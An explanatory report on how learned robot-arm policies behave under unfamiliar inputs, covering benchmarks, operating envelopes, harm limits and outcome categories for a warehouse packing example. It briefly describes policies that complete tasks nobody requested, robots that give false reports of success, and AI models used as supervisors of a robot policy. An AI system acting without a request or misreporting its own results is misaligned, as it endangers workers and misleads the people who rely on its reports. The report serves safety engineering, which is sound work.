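# Safe behaviour of robot manipulation systems under out-of-distribution inputs

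## What happens when a manipulation robot meets unfamiliar inputs

A manipulation robot grasps, moves or assembles objects, usually with one or two jointed arms that end in grippers. Most of those in use today repeat a path that an engineer programmed. A welding arm in a car plant, for example, can join the same two types of metal parts thousands of times because the plant delivers them to the same spot every time. For a newer kind of robot, developers record people doing a task, train a neural network on the recordings, and let the network steer the arm from camera images. These robots can handle some variation in the scene. But they keep moving even when the objects, packaging or lighting no longer resemble the recordings, and their training does not guarantee that those motions will suit the new conditions.

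A policy is the learned program that controls a robot arm. It takes in camera images, readings from the arm's joints and often an instruction, and outputs motions. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a policy built on a model already trained on images and text, so it can take instructions in ordinary words.

### From demonstrations to motions

Developers usually train a robot by having a person steer it through the task by remote control hundreds of times, then training a model on the recordings, as the test's designer describes in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. This is called imitation learning. Its simplest and most common form, behavioural cloning, treats the recordings as pairs of what the cameras showed at one moment and what the demonstrator did next. Training adjusts the network until it gives the demonstrator's motions a high probability.

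Most policies predict several motions at once. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, give the standard definition. Write o_t for the observation at time t and a_t for the motion at that time. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises the sum, over all recorded moments, of

log π(a_t, a_{t+1}, …, a_{t+k−1} | o_t).

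The k motions together are called an action chunk. The robot carries out all or part of the chunk without new camera input, then uses a new observation to get the next chunk. ACT was one of the two systems that introduced this practice, and nearly every large training effort since has used it.

In an invented example with illustrative numbers, a packing arm lifts goods off a conveyor and puts them into shipping boxes. Its developers trained its policy on 400 demonstrations, all with matte cardboard cartons under bright daytime lamps. The policy predicts motions in chunks of 16. The arm carries out the first five, which takes a quarter of a second, and then the policy gets new images and predicts the next chunk. One complete attempt at packing an item, called a rollout, lasts about ten seconds, so the policy produces about 40 chunks. One evening, the warehouse has dimmed half its lamps and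 a supplier has switched to glossy, flexible pouches.

### Why the policy does not decline

A person who had only ever packed cartons might ask a colleague about the first pouch, but the policy has no equivalent of asking. It is a neural network, which computes an output from any numbers it receives, so it produces an action chunk from a photograph of a pouch and would also produce one from a completely black image.

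The training data make this worse. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, point out that behavioural cloning pairs every training input with a demonstrated action, and that some developers also delete the moments in which the robot stood still. The training data therefore contain no examples in which the robot should stay still. The researchers gave six trained VLA policies an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks, starting each policy from 200 different arrangements of the scene. All six policies moved the arm every time, and five completed a task nobody had requested in 30.5% to 94.0% of attempts. Beginning every instruction with a warning to stay still unless there was a task to do stopped none of the six.

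Jang and colleagues varied the instructions but not the images, so their figures are direct evidence about missing commands but only indirect evidence about glossy pouches. The cause they identify also applies to the packing arm, because its 400 demonstrations contain no image that the developers paired with "leave this one".

An obvious remedy is to train the robot on examples in which it should stay still. Jang and colleagues tried this by replacing 15% of the training instructions with blanks, vague requests or random letters, and setting the correct response to no motion. On blank and meaningless instructions, the three resulting policies completed no tasks and touched almost nothing, but only one reliably kept the arm in place. With the other two, the arm often drifted by five centimetres or more. When an instruction named an object that was not in the scene, all three policies moved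 the arm every time and completed some other task in 66% to 70% of attempts. The extra training had taught them what a blank instruction looks like, but not how to tell when a task is impossible.

That result is discouraging for efforts to fix the problem through training, because developers can supply examples of holding still only for situations they have thought of. Instructions alone can create many situations in which a robot should hold still. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether robotic agents abstain when they should, includes ambiguous references, contradictory demands and physically impossible requests, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup.

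### How a small error grows

Distribution shift occurs when the inputs a policy receives in use follow a different pattern from those in its training data. The pouches and the dim light are shifts that come from outside the robot. The robot's own motions also cause shift, which can turn a small error into a failed rollout.

Glare on the film of the evening's first pouch causes the gripper to close a centimetre from where a demonstrator would have closed it. That error would hardly matter on a carton, but here the fingers pinch loose film and the contents slide to one end. A quarter of a second later, the cameras show a sagging pouch hanging at an angle, unlike anything in the demonstrations. The policy still produces a chunk of actions. The arm swings towards the box at a speed that suited cartons, the pouch swings with it, and the next image is even less familiar. In this process, called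 compounding error, each error produces an input further from the training data, where the next error is likely to be larger.

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) traces the problem to behavioural cloning, which fits the demonstrator's actions in the situations the demonstrator was in but constrains little about what the policy does once it has drifted from them. Skilled demonstrators seldom drift, so their recordings contain few recoveries to imitate.

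How fast the drift grows depends on the task and the physics. If each step multiplies a deviation by ρ, then after j steps it is ρ^j times its original size. With ρ = 1.1, an error of 2 millimetres grows to about 20 millimetres after 24 steps. With ρ = 0.9, it shrinks to less than 0.2 millimetres. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) starts from the known result that imitation errors can grow exponentially with task length. It proves that action chunks prevent this under some conditions and more varied demonstrations prevent it under others. Both proofs centre on stability, the control-theory term for whether a disturbance dies away by itself.

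Goyal measured whether disturbances die away in twelve simulated tasks, ranging from simple pick-and-place to precise insertion. At many moments in recorded demonstrations, he changed one motion by roughly the size of a trained policy's typical error, replayed the remaining motions unchanged, and tracked the gap between the changed and original runs. Over 24 steps, the gap grew at a rate equal to a doubling or more in 3% to 31% of moments, depending on the task. It shrank at a comparable rate in at most 5.5% of moments, and in most it did neither clearly. The growth came mostly in the first few steps and then levelled off, so assuming purely exponential growth overstates the gap over longer stretches. When Goyal let a policy choose a new motion after every step, the clear growth often disappeared, but the gap still rarely closed.

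Small errors do not always grow, but they seldom correct themselves. The tests used small nudges in familiar scenes, where a policy performs best, so they do not show how much worse the errors get when the gripper holds an unfamiliar object such as a pouch. Executing motions in chunks does not explain these errors, even though the arm relies on an old image during each chunk. Lazzati and colleagues found that chunked policies suffer less from compounding error than policies that choose one motion at a time from the latest image.

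### Novelty, incompetence and danger

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those the policy was trained on, whether or not the policy can handle it. The last clause matters because people often confuse three separate properties. A robot that clears cups from a table illustrates all three.

- **Novelty:** the input looks new. Somebody puts out a cup with an unfamiliar picture on it, and the robot picks it up as well as any other.
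- **Incompetence:** the policy cannot do the task on this input. The cup is one from the training data, but its handle faces the wall, and the robot's usual grasp misses.
- **Danger:** an error on this input would do harm. The cup holds hot coffee and stands next to somebody's hand.

Unfamiliar inputs do not reliably make a robot fail. In *EqC*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) report that a VLA model called π0 succeeded in 94.2% of attempts at a set of simulated tasks, but in 79.6% when the lighting changed and 15.8% when the camera changed. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) looks for anomalies in the features that a policy computes from an image, on the grounds that these indicate failure better than anomalies in the image itself.

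Agia (2026), in the Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, warns that changes too slight for a person to notice may take a policy outside the conditions in which its training data support reliable behaviour. Because the policy's inner workings are opaque, operators cannot easily tell when this has happened, and the arm may be about to fail in a scene that looks ordinary to them.

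Danger depends on what surrounds the robot and what it is holding. A pouch of rice and a pouch of drain cleaner can look much alike to a camera and lead the packing arm to the same clumsy grasp, but only the drain cleaner will burn someone if the pouch splits. Behavioural cloning scores a motion by how closely it resembles the demonstrator's, so it does not account for how much harm a mistake would cause. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines safety in manipulation as preventing, detecting and limiting failures that can harm people, damage objects, break set constraints or leave the task beyond recovery. It stresses that a robot can behave unsafely on the way to completing a task. For example, an arm that packs every pouch but swings each one past a worker's face would still score perfectly on task completion.

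### Finish, stop or fail

When the packing arm encounters an unfamiliar pouch, it can finish the job, stop and signal for help, or fail, for instance by crushing the pouch or dropping it beside the box. The policy will not stop on its own, so someone has to add a way to stop it, typically a second program that monitors the policy and raises an alarm.

An alarm that stops the arm may miss a failure or interrupt a rollout that would have succeeded. Suppose that out of 1,000 pouches, the arm would pack 900 safely and fail on 100 if left alone. An alarm that goes off at every pouch would prevent all 100 failures but also interrupt 900 good rollouts. A more selective alarm might catch 80 of the failures and interrupt 90 good rollouts. Making it more sensitive would catch more of the remaining 20 failures but interrupt more good rollouts. A better alarm improves both numbers, but for any given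 alarm the operator has to choose a balance. If the pouches hold rice, a few split bags may matter less than constant calls for help, but if they hold drain cleaner, the split bags matter more.

Anthropic, an AI company, has tested general-purpose AI models as supervisors of a VLA policy. The supervised policy still does worse than the policy alone, although the best supervisors now close most of the gap. On tasks that the policy cannot do alone, the strongest supervisors give a net gain.

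### Where manipulation robots stand in late 2026

In *Where Autonomy Works* (February 2026), a review of the field for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain found manipulation robots in commercial use mainly where the surroundings are controlled and the task is simple. They gave warehouse picking their highest rating, production deployment. Roboticists they interviewed put its reliability above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%. One of their examples, Amazon's Vulcan arm, works in an area without people and calls for a human when it cannot handle an item.

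Rivière and Denain rated the task most similar to the packing arm's a grade or two lower, as validated in the laboratory. This task was sorting mixed cartons, padded envelopes and plastic bags on a conveyor. The best evidence was a one-hour unedited demonstration by a humanoid robot from the company Figure. The robot handled about 95% of packages correctly, at roughly a quarter of a human worker's speed, but the demonstration did not show that its skill extended to other types or sizes of package.

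Deployment has grown since then. By December 2026, Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots, which unload boxes from trailers and containers, had moved 50 million boxes and were handling about 800,000 a week (Robotics & Automation News, 2026, *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes*). At that volume, something would go wrong with 800 boxes a week if the robots were 99.9% reliable, and with 8,000 if they were 99% reliable. The logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik plan to put up to 1,000 humanoid robots into warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, 2026, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*). Amazon presented a multi-armed system called Blue Jay in October 2025 (Greenawalt, 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*), but had stopped using it in its operations by late February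 2026, while keeping the underlying technology.

Robots' manipulation skills are improving faster than some specialists expected. The test designer interviewed by Scientific American had assumed that robots would need a sense of touch to turn a key or spread peanut butter, then learned that Physical Intelligence's robots do both using only cameras. There is much less evidence that these skills transfer to new objects and places. Rivière and Denain call this transfer the main bottleneck and advise readers not to assume it unless a demonstration has explicitly tested for it.

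## Listing the unfamiliar conditions and what the robot must do in each

If a robot's skills may not transfer to new objects and places, the people who run it have to decide in advance which ones to allow. An operating envelope records that decision in writing. It lists the conditions in which they intend the robot to work, sets limits on each one, and states what the robot must do inside and outside those limits. Without an envelope, two people who watched the packing arm stop at a glossy pouch could disagree about whether it had worked properly and have no agreed standard to check.

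### Writing the envelope

The first step is to list everything that could differ from the training data. For the packing arm, this includes the item's shape, mass, friction, packaging and contents, the brightness, colour and direction of the light, and any clutter on the conveyor. It also includes changes to the robot itself, such as a bumped camera or worn gripper pads, because the policy learned with the camera in one position and fresh pads.

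In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven changes to a robot's hardware and setup, four of which did not affect its camera images. One was a calibration error between camera and arm, which makes the arm carry out every command at a slight angle. Another was a control loop running faster or slower than in training. Staff watching the camera feed would not notice either change, so the envelope should name a check that would detect them.

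Each factor then needs measurable levels, such as 300 lux on a light meter rather than "dim". *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of change in an object's mass and friction: 0.8 to 1.25 times the normal value, 0.67 to 1.5 times, and 0.5 to 2 times. Softness has no obvious unit, but the packing team could hold each pack by one end and measure how many centimetres it sags.

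Finally, each level gets one required behaviour.

- **Succeed:** the robot must finish the task safely, and a stop counts against it.
- **Succeed or stop:** the robot may finish safely or stop safely.
- **Always stop:** the robot must not attempt the task. A finished attempt breaks the rule even if nothing went wrong.

"Always stop" suits conditions in which a mistake would do serious harm, and conditions that nobody has tested. The envelope also needs some conditions in which the robot has to do its job. If all the remaining conditions required only "succeed or stop", a robot that never moved would meet every requirement.

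Here is an envelope for the packing arm. All its numbers are illustrative.

| Factor | Succeed | Succeed or stop | Always stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (longest side) | 10–30 cm | 5–10 cm or 30–40 cm | Under 5 cm or over 40 cm |
| Mass | Up to 800 g | 800–1,200 g | Over 1,200 g |
| Friction against the gripper pads (coefficient) | Over 0.5 | 0.3–0.5 | Under 0.3 |
| Packaging surface | Matte | Glossy and opaque | Transparent or mirrored |
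| Packaging softness (sag when held at one end) | Under 1 cm | 1–8 cm | Over 8 cm |
| Contents | Dry goods | Harmless liquids | Corrosive or flammable goods |
| Brightness at the conveyor | 500–1,000 lux | 150–500 lux | Under 150 or over 1,000 lux |
| Colour of light | Neutral white | Warm white | Any other colour |
| Direction of light | Within 20° of overhead | 20–50° from overhead | Lower than that, such as evening sun |
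| Clutter | One item within reach | Two or three items, not touching | More items, or any that overlap |
| Camera position | Within 0.5 cm and 1° of its calibrated place | Up to 1 cm or 2° away | Further away |
| Wear and setup of the arm | Pads under 5% worn, calibration checked today | Pads 5–10% worn, calibration checked this week | Pads more worn, or calibration older |

The evening's pouches are glossy, sag by 5 centimetres and arrive under 300 lux. The arm may try under any one of these conditions alone, but the table does not yet cover all three together. Twelve factors with three levels each give 531,441 combinations, far more than any team can test. One workable rule is to apply the strictest behaviour found in any row, and to stop the arm whenever two or more rows fall outside the "succeed" column, until somebody has tested that combination. Under this rule, the pouches go to a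 person, even with the lamps turned back up, because the pouches are still both glossy and soft. Glossy and soft is therefore the first combination worth testing.

The team can check for many of the listed conditions before the arm moves. A light sensor can measure brightness, the warehouse's stock records can provide an item's mass and contents, and a printed target fixed to the bench can show whether the camera has shifted. None of these checks depends on the policy detecting that an input is unfamiliar.

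### LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus

The next step is to decide how wide to set the limits. Most of the published evidence comes from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a single robot arm. Researchers usually test on four groups of ten tasks, which vary the positions of objects, the objects themselves, the goal, and the number of steps. In one task, the arm must put two moka pots on a stove, and a program checks whether everything ended up in the right place. The best policies succeed in well over 90% of attempts, so their scores do little to distinguish them.

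LIBERO-Plus keeps LIBERO's tasks but changes the conditions, with 10,030 variants in seven categories: camera viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background, image noise and the layout of objects. A policy normally gets one attempt at each variant.

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, tested six publicly released policies three times on both benchmarks. On ordinary LIBERO, each policy succeeded in 96.5% to 98.1% of attempts. On LIBERO-Plus, their average fell to 58.3% when the camera changed and 60.4% when the robot changed, but only to 95.4% when the lighting changed. Wang and colleagues consider only three of the six sets of results solid enough for strict comparison, but those three show the same pattern, averaging about 60%, 62% and 95%. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSeed*, tested a different policy and got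 similar figures: 65.7% for camera changes, 60.8% for changes to the arm's starting position and 94.9% for lighting changes.

A plausible reason for the gap is that moving the camera changes where objects appear in the picture, while dimmer light alters the pixels but leaves every object where it was in the picture. After the camera moves, a cup that appears in the same part of the image as before is in a different place on the table, so the old motion misses it. Wang and colleagues offer much the same explanation, although their experiment does not test it.

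The results also show why an ordinary LIBERO score is a poor way to choose a robot for changing conditions. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 scored highest on the unchanged tasks but fell to an average of 73.9% across the six kinds of change other than wording. The policy π0.5 scored lowest on the unchanged tasks and highest under change, at 85.3%.

### Small shifts in the camera and the arm

*M-WAM* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of a small camera shift and a large drop in brightness on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. Each policy ran from the same starting scenes with and without the change. Raising the cameras by 5 centimetres lowered the success rates of four existing policies by 39 to 57 percentage points. Cutting image brightness to 30% of normal lowered them by 7 to 12 points.

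The researchers' own policy, M-WAM, lost only 6.6 points from the camera shift. It trains partly by predicting how points in the scene will move in three dimensions, and it takes in each pixel's three-dimensional position as well as its colour. But the researchers recalculated those positions for the new camera height. In a warehouse, somebody would have to notice that the camera had moved and measure by how much before doing the same.

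LIBERO-RIG gives a better idea of where the limits should lie, because Cui and colleagues tested each change at five levels. At the lowest level, for example, they twisted the camera by 2 degrees, or moved the arm's base by 1 centimetre and turned it by 2 degrees. At the highest, they twisted the camera by 25 degrees, or moved the base by 15 centimetres and turned it by 25 degrees. Average success across eight policies and all the changes fell from 93.2% with the normal setup to 91.4% at the first level, 76.7% at the third and 50.9% at the fifth. Only the first level stayed within a 5% margin of normal performance. Moving the camera to a new mount reduced success the most, to 44.8% at the third level.

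These figures are why the packing arm's envelope has tight camera limits. Someone cleaning could easily knock the camera mount more than a centimetre out of place, and the arm would keep reaching as if the camera had not moved.

Training on varied images helps with some of these changes. Cui and colleagues compared two versions of the same policy, one of which had further training on the kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus. When the camera moved, that version succeeded 78.7% of the time, against 59.0% for the other. On calibration errors and the other changes outside its camera training, the two versions were within two percentage points of each other. A supplier's statement that its robot was "trained on varied conditions" is therefore useful only with a list of those conditions.

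Errors in the arm's own position readings are harder to judge because the evidence conflicts. When Cui and colleagues added noise to the hand position that the policy receives, success barely changed (93.1% against 93.2%). In a similar test by Chen and colleagues in LIBERO-MOR, seven policies kept on average only 39% of their normal success. Both groups tested π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, so the choice of policies does not fully explain the disagreement. Their noise levels differed somewhat. Cui and colleagues also found that 2 centimetres of noise cut OpenVLA-OFT's success from 96% to 47% if it reached the controller that moves the joints, rather than only the policy. But Chen and colleagues describe their noise as affecting only the policy's inputs, so this finding does not resolve the conflict. The packing team would have to test the effect of such errors on its own arm.

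LIBERO-MOR also shows that performance can drop sharply as a change becomes more severe. It tests seven policies under 22 changes to vision, language, position readings, motion commands and the objects themselves, at three levels of severity. The policies succeeded in 79% to 97% of attempts under normal conditions and in 40% to 63% with the changes. π0.5 kept 67% of its normal success rate with mild motion blur, 36% with medium blur and less than 1% with strong blur. Another policy, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% at all three levels, so a test with only mild blur would have rated the two policies about equal.

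### Changes during an attempt and changes in combination

In most of these tests, the new condition is in place before the robot starts. A warehouse can also change during an attempt, such as when a timer switches off the lamps or a worker nudges the item. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such changes with 8,000 pairs of simulated attempts. Both attempts in a pair start from the same state and use the same motions until the gripper approaches the object. Then one continues as before and the other gets a single lasting change, such as a moved target, a shifted camera or different lighting, so any later difference between them comes from that change.

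All fourteen policies' success rates fell after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Even the policy with the highest success rate after a change failed in 20.8% of the cases it would otherwise have completed. Moving the target or its destination lowered success rates by 21 to 52 points, and camera shifts and image noise lowered them by 13 to 50. Changes to lighting, surface appearance and clutter, taken together, reduced them by 1 to 16 points.

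Working in chunks can delay a policy's reaction to a change, so Zhang and colleagues varied how often the policies received a new image, using 800 of the pairs. The frequency affected the results, but the policies succeeded less often with a change than without one at every setting they tried. An envelope should therefore specify whether each limit applies only at the start or throughout the attempt. The packing arm's brightness limit has to hold throughout, so the light sensor must keep measuring after the arm starts to move.

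Several changes can also occur together, as they did with the evening's pouches. LIBERO-RIG and LIBERO-MOR change one thing at a time, which makes causes easier to identify but leaves combinations untested. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) test 19 factors separately in 28 simulated tasks and include a condition that applies all the changes at once. They regard such combinations as the hardest conditions a policy may meet. This condition is a useful stress test, but the packing team could not tell from a low score whether the combination of glossy packaging and dim light causes problems. To find out, the team needs to test the pairs and triples it expects to see.

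### Why a good average under changed light is not enough

Lighting seems to be the least of the packing arm's problems, but results vary widely around the 95% average, both between policies and between tests of the same policy. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, π0.5 succeeded in 96.8% of the LIBERO-Plus lighting variants. In LIBERO-MOR, it succeeded in about 75% of attempts when brightness changed, which is 76.8% of its normal success rate. Fast-WAM scored 94.2% on the LIBERO-Plus lighting variants according to Wang and colleagues but 78.2% according to Wu and colleagues, possibly because the groups used different trained versions. Wu and colleagues also report just 28.6% for a policy called LingBot-VA, but it did badly in all seven categories, so lighting may not be its particular weakness.

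Dim light can also blur the image, because the camera may need a longer exposure, which blurs anything that moves. Wu and colleagues darkened the finished images, so their test left out this blur. Chen and colleagues tested blur separately and found it much worse for π0.5 than reduced brightness. The packing arm swings its pouches past the camera at speed, so in dim evening light the blur could cause more trouble than the darkness.

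Real robots have also struggled under coloured light. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking VLA*, lit a two-armed robot's workspace with blue, red, pink, green and warm-white lamps, and gave each policy five attempts per colour at each of five tasks. On the two tasks that required picking out particular lettered or numbered blocks, the best policy succeeded in 90% of attempts under normal light, but in only 48% and 68% under the coloured lamps. These rates come from only 20 attempts per task under normal light and 25 under the coloured lamps.

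Lu and colleagues report only the total across the five colours for each task. The 48% is 12 successes in 25 attempts, and the 68% is 17 in 25. Either total could include a colour under which the robot never succeeded. If a warehouse uses red warning lamps, its staff need the result for red, which the total doesn't show.

The same difficulty affects the large simulated tests. Ma and colleagues' policy failed on 58 of 1,142 lighting variants. Because each variant was tried only once, those failures could be random or could cluster in one kind of light, such as glare from a low lamp. A warehouse keeps the same lamps on all evening, so if its lighting fell in such a cluster, the arm would fail on pouch after pouch, even though its benchmark average was 95%.

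LIBERO-MAX tested two fixed versions of each change, and π0.5's success rate differed by 35.6 points between the two versions of the camera shift. Because the exact setting can matter this much, the packing team should test the edges of a brightness range and its worst lamp directions before putting that range in the "succeed" column. This requires a deliberate search rather than a sample of typical evenings.

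### Glossy, transparent and soft packaging

There is much less evidence about changes in packaging. None of LIBERO-Plus, LIBERO-RIG, LIBERO-MOR and LIBERO-MAX includes a change from stiff to soft packaging, and Colosseum V2 simulates only rigid objects. A pouch that folds, slides and reflects lamp light is difficult to simulate, so the useful tests are mostly on real robots.

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes the closest match to the packing arm, a Siemens factory project in Erlangen, Germany. The robot had to take a transparent bag of accessories from a pile, put it into the space left in a cardboard package, and make sure nothing stuck out above the level at which the package closes. The team adapted the pretrained model π0.5 to this task and collected 2,535 recordings at the factory, about ten hours in total, over repeated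 rounds of training and testing. Some recordings showed how to recover from particular failures.

That is more than six times the packing arm's 400 recordings, for one task at one site. Siemens chose to train for the transparent bag on site and did not expect a general policy to handle it unaided. The packing team has no recordings of transparent packs, so it has good reason to keep those packs in the "always stop" column.

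*Training-free Suction Grasp Detection for Deformed Aseptic Cartons Using Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests damaged packs in a way the packing team could copy. The researchers deformed 40 beverage cartons of different sizes and colours to several levels and measured how well a real arm with a suction cup could pick them up at each level. The packing team could similarly sort its pouches into levels of sag and test each level separately. The paper's results apply only indirectly to a policy that learned its motions from demonstrations, because its system finds the cartons with a general-purpose AI model and then uses geometry to choose where to attach the cup.

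*Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) reports that a simple mirror can make robot policies fail. The researchers ran five policies on eight tasks with reflections in the scene and compared each policy's results with its own results without a mirror. One policy was GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model that controlled the robot through a set of motion tools. A mirror shows a convincing copy of an object where there is nothing to grasp. Glossy film produces smaller, more distorted reflections, so the mirror result is a reason to test glossy pouches, but it doesn't show how often they will cause failures.

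### What success rates leave out

Most of these figures come from simulation, and Morgan and colleagues tested how well such figures predict a real robot's performance. They trained one policy for a real arm and tested it on five tasks under seven conditions, with 20 attempts at each combination. The simulated success rates accounted for only about half of the variation in the real ones (R² = 0.49). Simulation was better at predicting what share of its normal success rate the robot would keep after each change, with an average error of 12.3 percentage points. The packing team can therefore reasonably use simulated results to decide which changes to test first, but it should not copy a simulated success rate into its envelope as a forecast.

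A more basic limitation is that these benchmarks score only task completion, so the arm that swings pouches past a worker's face would get full marks. Wang and colleagues warn against using the scores to justify running a robot unsupervised, because they don't measure how hard the robot collides with things, how close people are or how the robot recovers from real failures.

The benchmarks therefore don't measure most of the envelope. They give some guidance on the "succeed" column, but an arm that stops safely at a strange pouch and one that throws it across the room both score zero. For every condition marked "succeed or stop" or "always stop", the packing team will have to run its own tests and record how each attempt ended.

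## Telling a safe stop from an unsafe failure

The packing team needs more categories than "succeeded" and "failed" to record how each attempt ended. A judge can sort the attempts by checking whether the robot completed the task, whether it exceeded a harm limit, and whether it stopped and reported that it had stopped. A harm limit is a boundary the team sets before testing, such as the maximum force the arm may apply or the maximum height from which it may drop an item.

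### Six outcomes

| Outcome | Test that the judge applies to the log and video |
|---|---|
| Clean success | The item is in its box, and the robot broke no harm limit at any point. |
| Unsafe success | The item is in its box, but the robot broke at least one harm limit on the way. |
| Safe stop | The item is not packed and the robot broke no limit. The arm ended the attempt, anything it holds is secure, a worker can clear the scene, and the log contains a stop signal. |
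| Needless stop | The rollout passes every test for a safe stop, but the robot would have finished safely if the team had let it continue. |
| Silent failure | The item is not packed and the robot broke no limit, but the log contains no stop signal, or contains a false report of success. |
| Unsafe failure | The item is not packed, and the robot broke at least one limit before or after any stop. |

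The judge should first look for harm, from the start of the recording until a worker has cleared the scene. The judge then decides whether the robot did the task, using the video and the item itself, never the robot's own report. If a person catches a falling pouch, the rollout still counts as an unsafe failure, because otherwise the rescue would hide the failure.

The outcome is only what happened, and whether it was acceptable depends on the operating envelope. Drain cleaner is outside the envelope, so handling it is unacceptable even if the robot completes the task without error.

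Published benchmarks usually have fewer categories. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts attempts at simulated household tasks into four outcomes, by whether the robot succeeded and whether it broke a safety rule. Attempts end only when the robot reaches the goal or runs out of time, so "safe but unsuccessful" covers everything from an arm that never moved to one that fumbled harmlessly until time ran out. A warehouse needs to separate silent failures from stops, because staff will not come to help if they do not know that the arm has failed.

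### Setting the harm limits

Kim and colleagues divide safety in manipulation into four kinds, which make a useful checklist for choosing limits.

- **Physical safety** concerns harm to people, objects, surroundings and the robot itself.
- **Procedural safety** concerns the order of steps and whether the task remains recoverable. One group of tasks in ManiGuard, for example, requires the robot to close a jar before lifting it.
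- **Operational safety** means avoiding states in which the robot should no longer continue by itself. For the packing arm, this includes carrying on after the camera has moved.
- **Semantic safety** concerns dangerous instructions and misunderstood goals, such as packing a leaking bottle because the order listed it.

The packing team might set the following limits. All the numbers are illustrative.

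| What the judge checks | Limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 100 N against anything except the item, 40 N on the item | Force readings in the log |
| Speed | 25 cm per second when anybody is within 1 metre | Joint log and floor scanner |
| Distance to people | Arm and load at least 50 cm away, and never above a person | Floor scanner and a second camera |
| Held item | No slip over 2 cm, fall over 5 cm, leak, tear or crushing | Video, and inspection afterwards |
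| Other items | None pushed more than 1 cm | Video |
| State of the scene | One worker can clear it within two minutes, without tools | Timed after the rollout |

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides limits to start from. It allows up to 200 newtons of contact force, 5 millimetres of movement in objects the robot should leave alone, 15 degrees of tilt while carrying, and 2 centimetres of slip. These values come from safety standards, hardware limits and other outside references so that the robots under test would not influence them, but the paper stresses that meeting the limits does not certify a real robot as safe. It also drops any limit that the task requires the robot to break, such as the tilt limit when a robot has to tilt a bottle to slide it into a wine rack.

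Other limits describe what should happen over time. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) requires a grasp to stay stable until release, and every released object to come to rest. If the arm hits a drawer or door, it must pull back and return the drawer or door to a safe position. Rules like these would detect the failure if the arm placed a pouch neatly on the edge of a box and the pouch slid off a second later.

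Video is not enough to judge force. In the simulated kitchens that Fan and colleagues tested, half of the rollouts that broke a force limit never exceeded it for longer than four control steps, or at most a fifth of a second. On the tabletop tasks, half never exceeded it for longer than one step. Tilted and displaced objects usually stayed that way for much longer. The packing arm's log therefore has to record force at every control step, on the same clock as the video. If the two clocks were half a second apart, a judge could easily conclude that the arm stopped before a blow when it stopped after it.

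### A robot that took a man for a box?

Fan and colleagues tested only scenes without people, so they set no limit on how close the robot may come to a person. That limit matters most for a robot that works near people. Industrial robots killed or injured 355 people in South Korea from 2011 to 2020, of whom 29 died, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*. In 53% of cases, the machine caught or pinched the person.

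The accident behind that headline happened on 7 November 2023 at a bell pepper packing plant in Goseong. A robot that lifted boxes onto pallets grabbed a man in his forties and pressed him against a conveyor, and he died of head and chest injuries. He worked for a robotics company and had come to check the machine. The next day, The Korea Times (2023) relayed a Yonhap news agency report, citing police, that the robot appeared to have identified him as a box.

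A day later, the police gave the Associated Press a different account, Kim reports in *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*. Security video showed the man moving close to the robot with a box in his hands, which probably triggered it. One police official said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box", and another said the machine did not use advanced AI. Early evidence suggested human error more than a fault. The police had established how the man died, but they were still checking for defects and safety problems and had not determined who or what was to blame.

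The accident is therefore poor evidence that learned policies mistake people for objects. If the later account is right, the sensors detected a real box and the machine picked it up as designed. *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013), from Western Australia's workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes a similar death at a fertiliser factory. An operator entered the fenced area while the robot still had power. He accidentally set off a light sensor, and the arm trapped him against steel rollers.

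A judge would score both deaths as unsafe failures without deciding who was at fault, because the distance limit applies whatever the cause. The Korean injury figures also show why the judge has to keep checking force after the arm stops. An arm that freezes with somebody's hand underneath may still be crushing it.

### Hard cases

If a larger arm detects a fault, halts and sounds its alarm while holding a 20-kilogram box above a worker's head, it has failed unsafely, even though it has touched nobody and has reported the stop. The distance limit covers the load as well as the arm, and the box could kill the worker if the grip failed. The robot broke the limit when it carried the box over the worker, so even a perfect stop at that point would have come too late. The judge scores only the result, and the arm's designers have to work out how to halt it without creating this kind of hazard.

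If an arm holding a glass jar opens its gripper 40 centimetres above the conveyor, the rollout is an unsafe failure even if the jar survives. The limit applies to how far the jar falls, because the next jar may break. If the arm lowers the jar until it stands on the belt, lets go and signals, the rollout is a safe stop.

**Declaring success on a crushed pouch.** The robot has released the pouch into its box and reported that it has finished, but the contents are crushed. This is an unsafe success if the task was only to pack the pouch, and an unsafe failure if the task was to pack it undamaged, so the team should write down the task definition beforehand. The scheme above defines the task as getting the item into the box and covers damage under the harm limits, so this is an unsafe success. The judge should also log the false report, because the staff who ship the box will rely on it.

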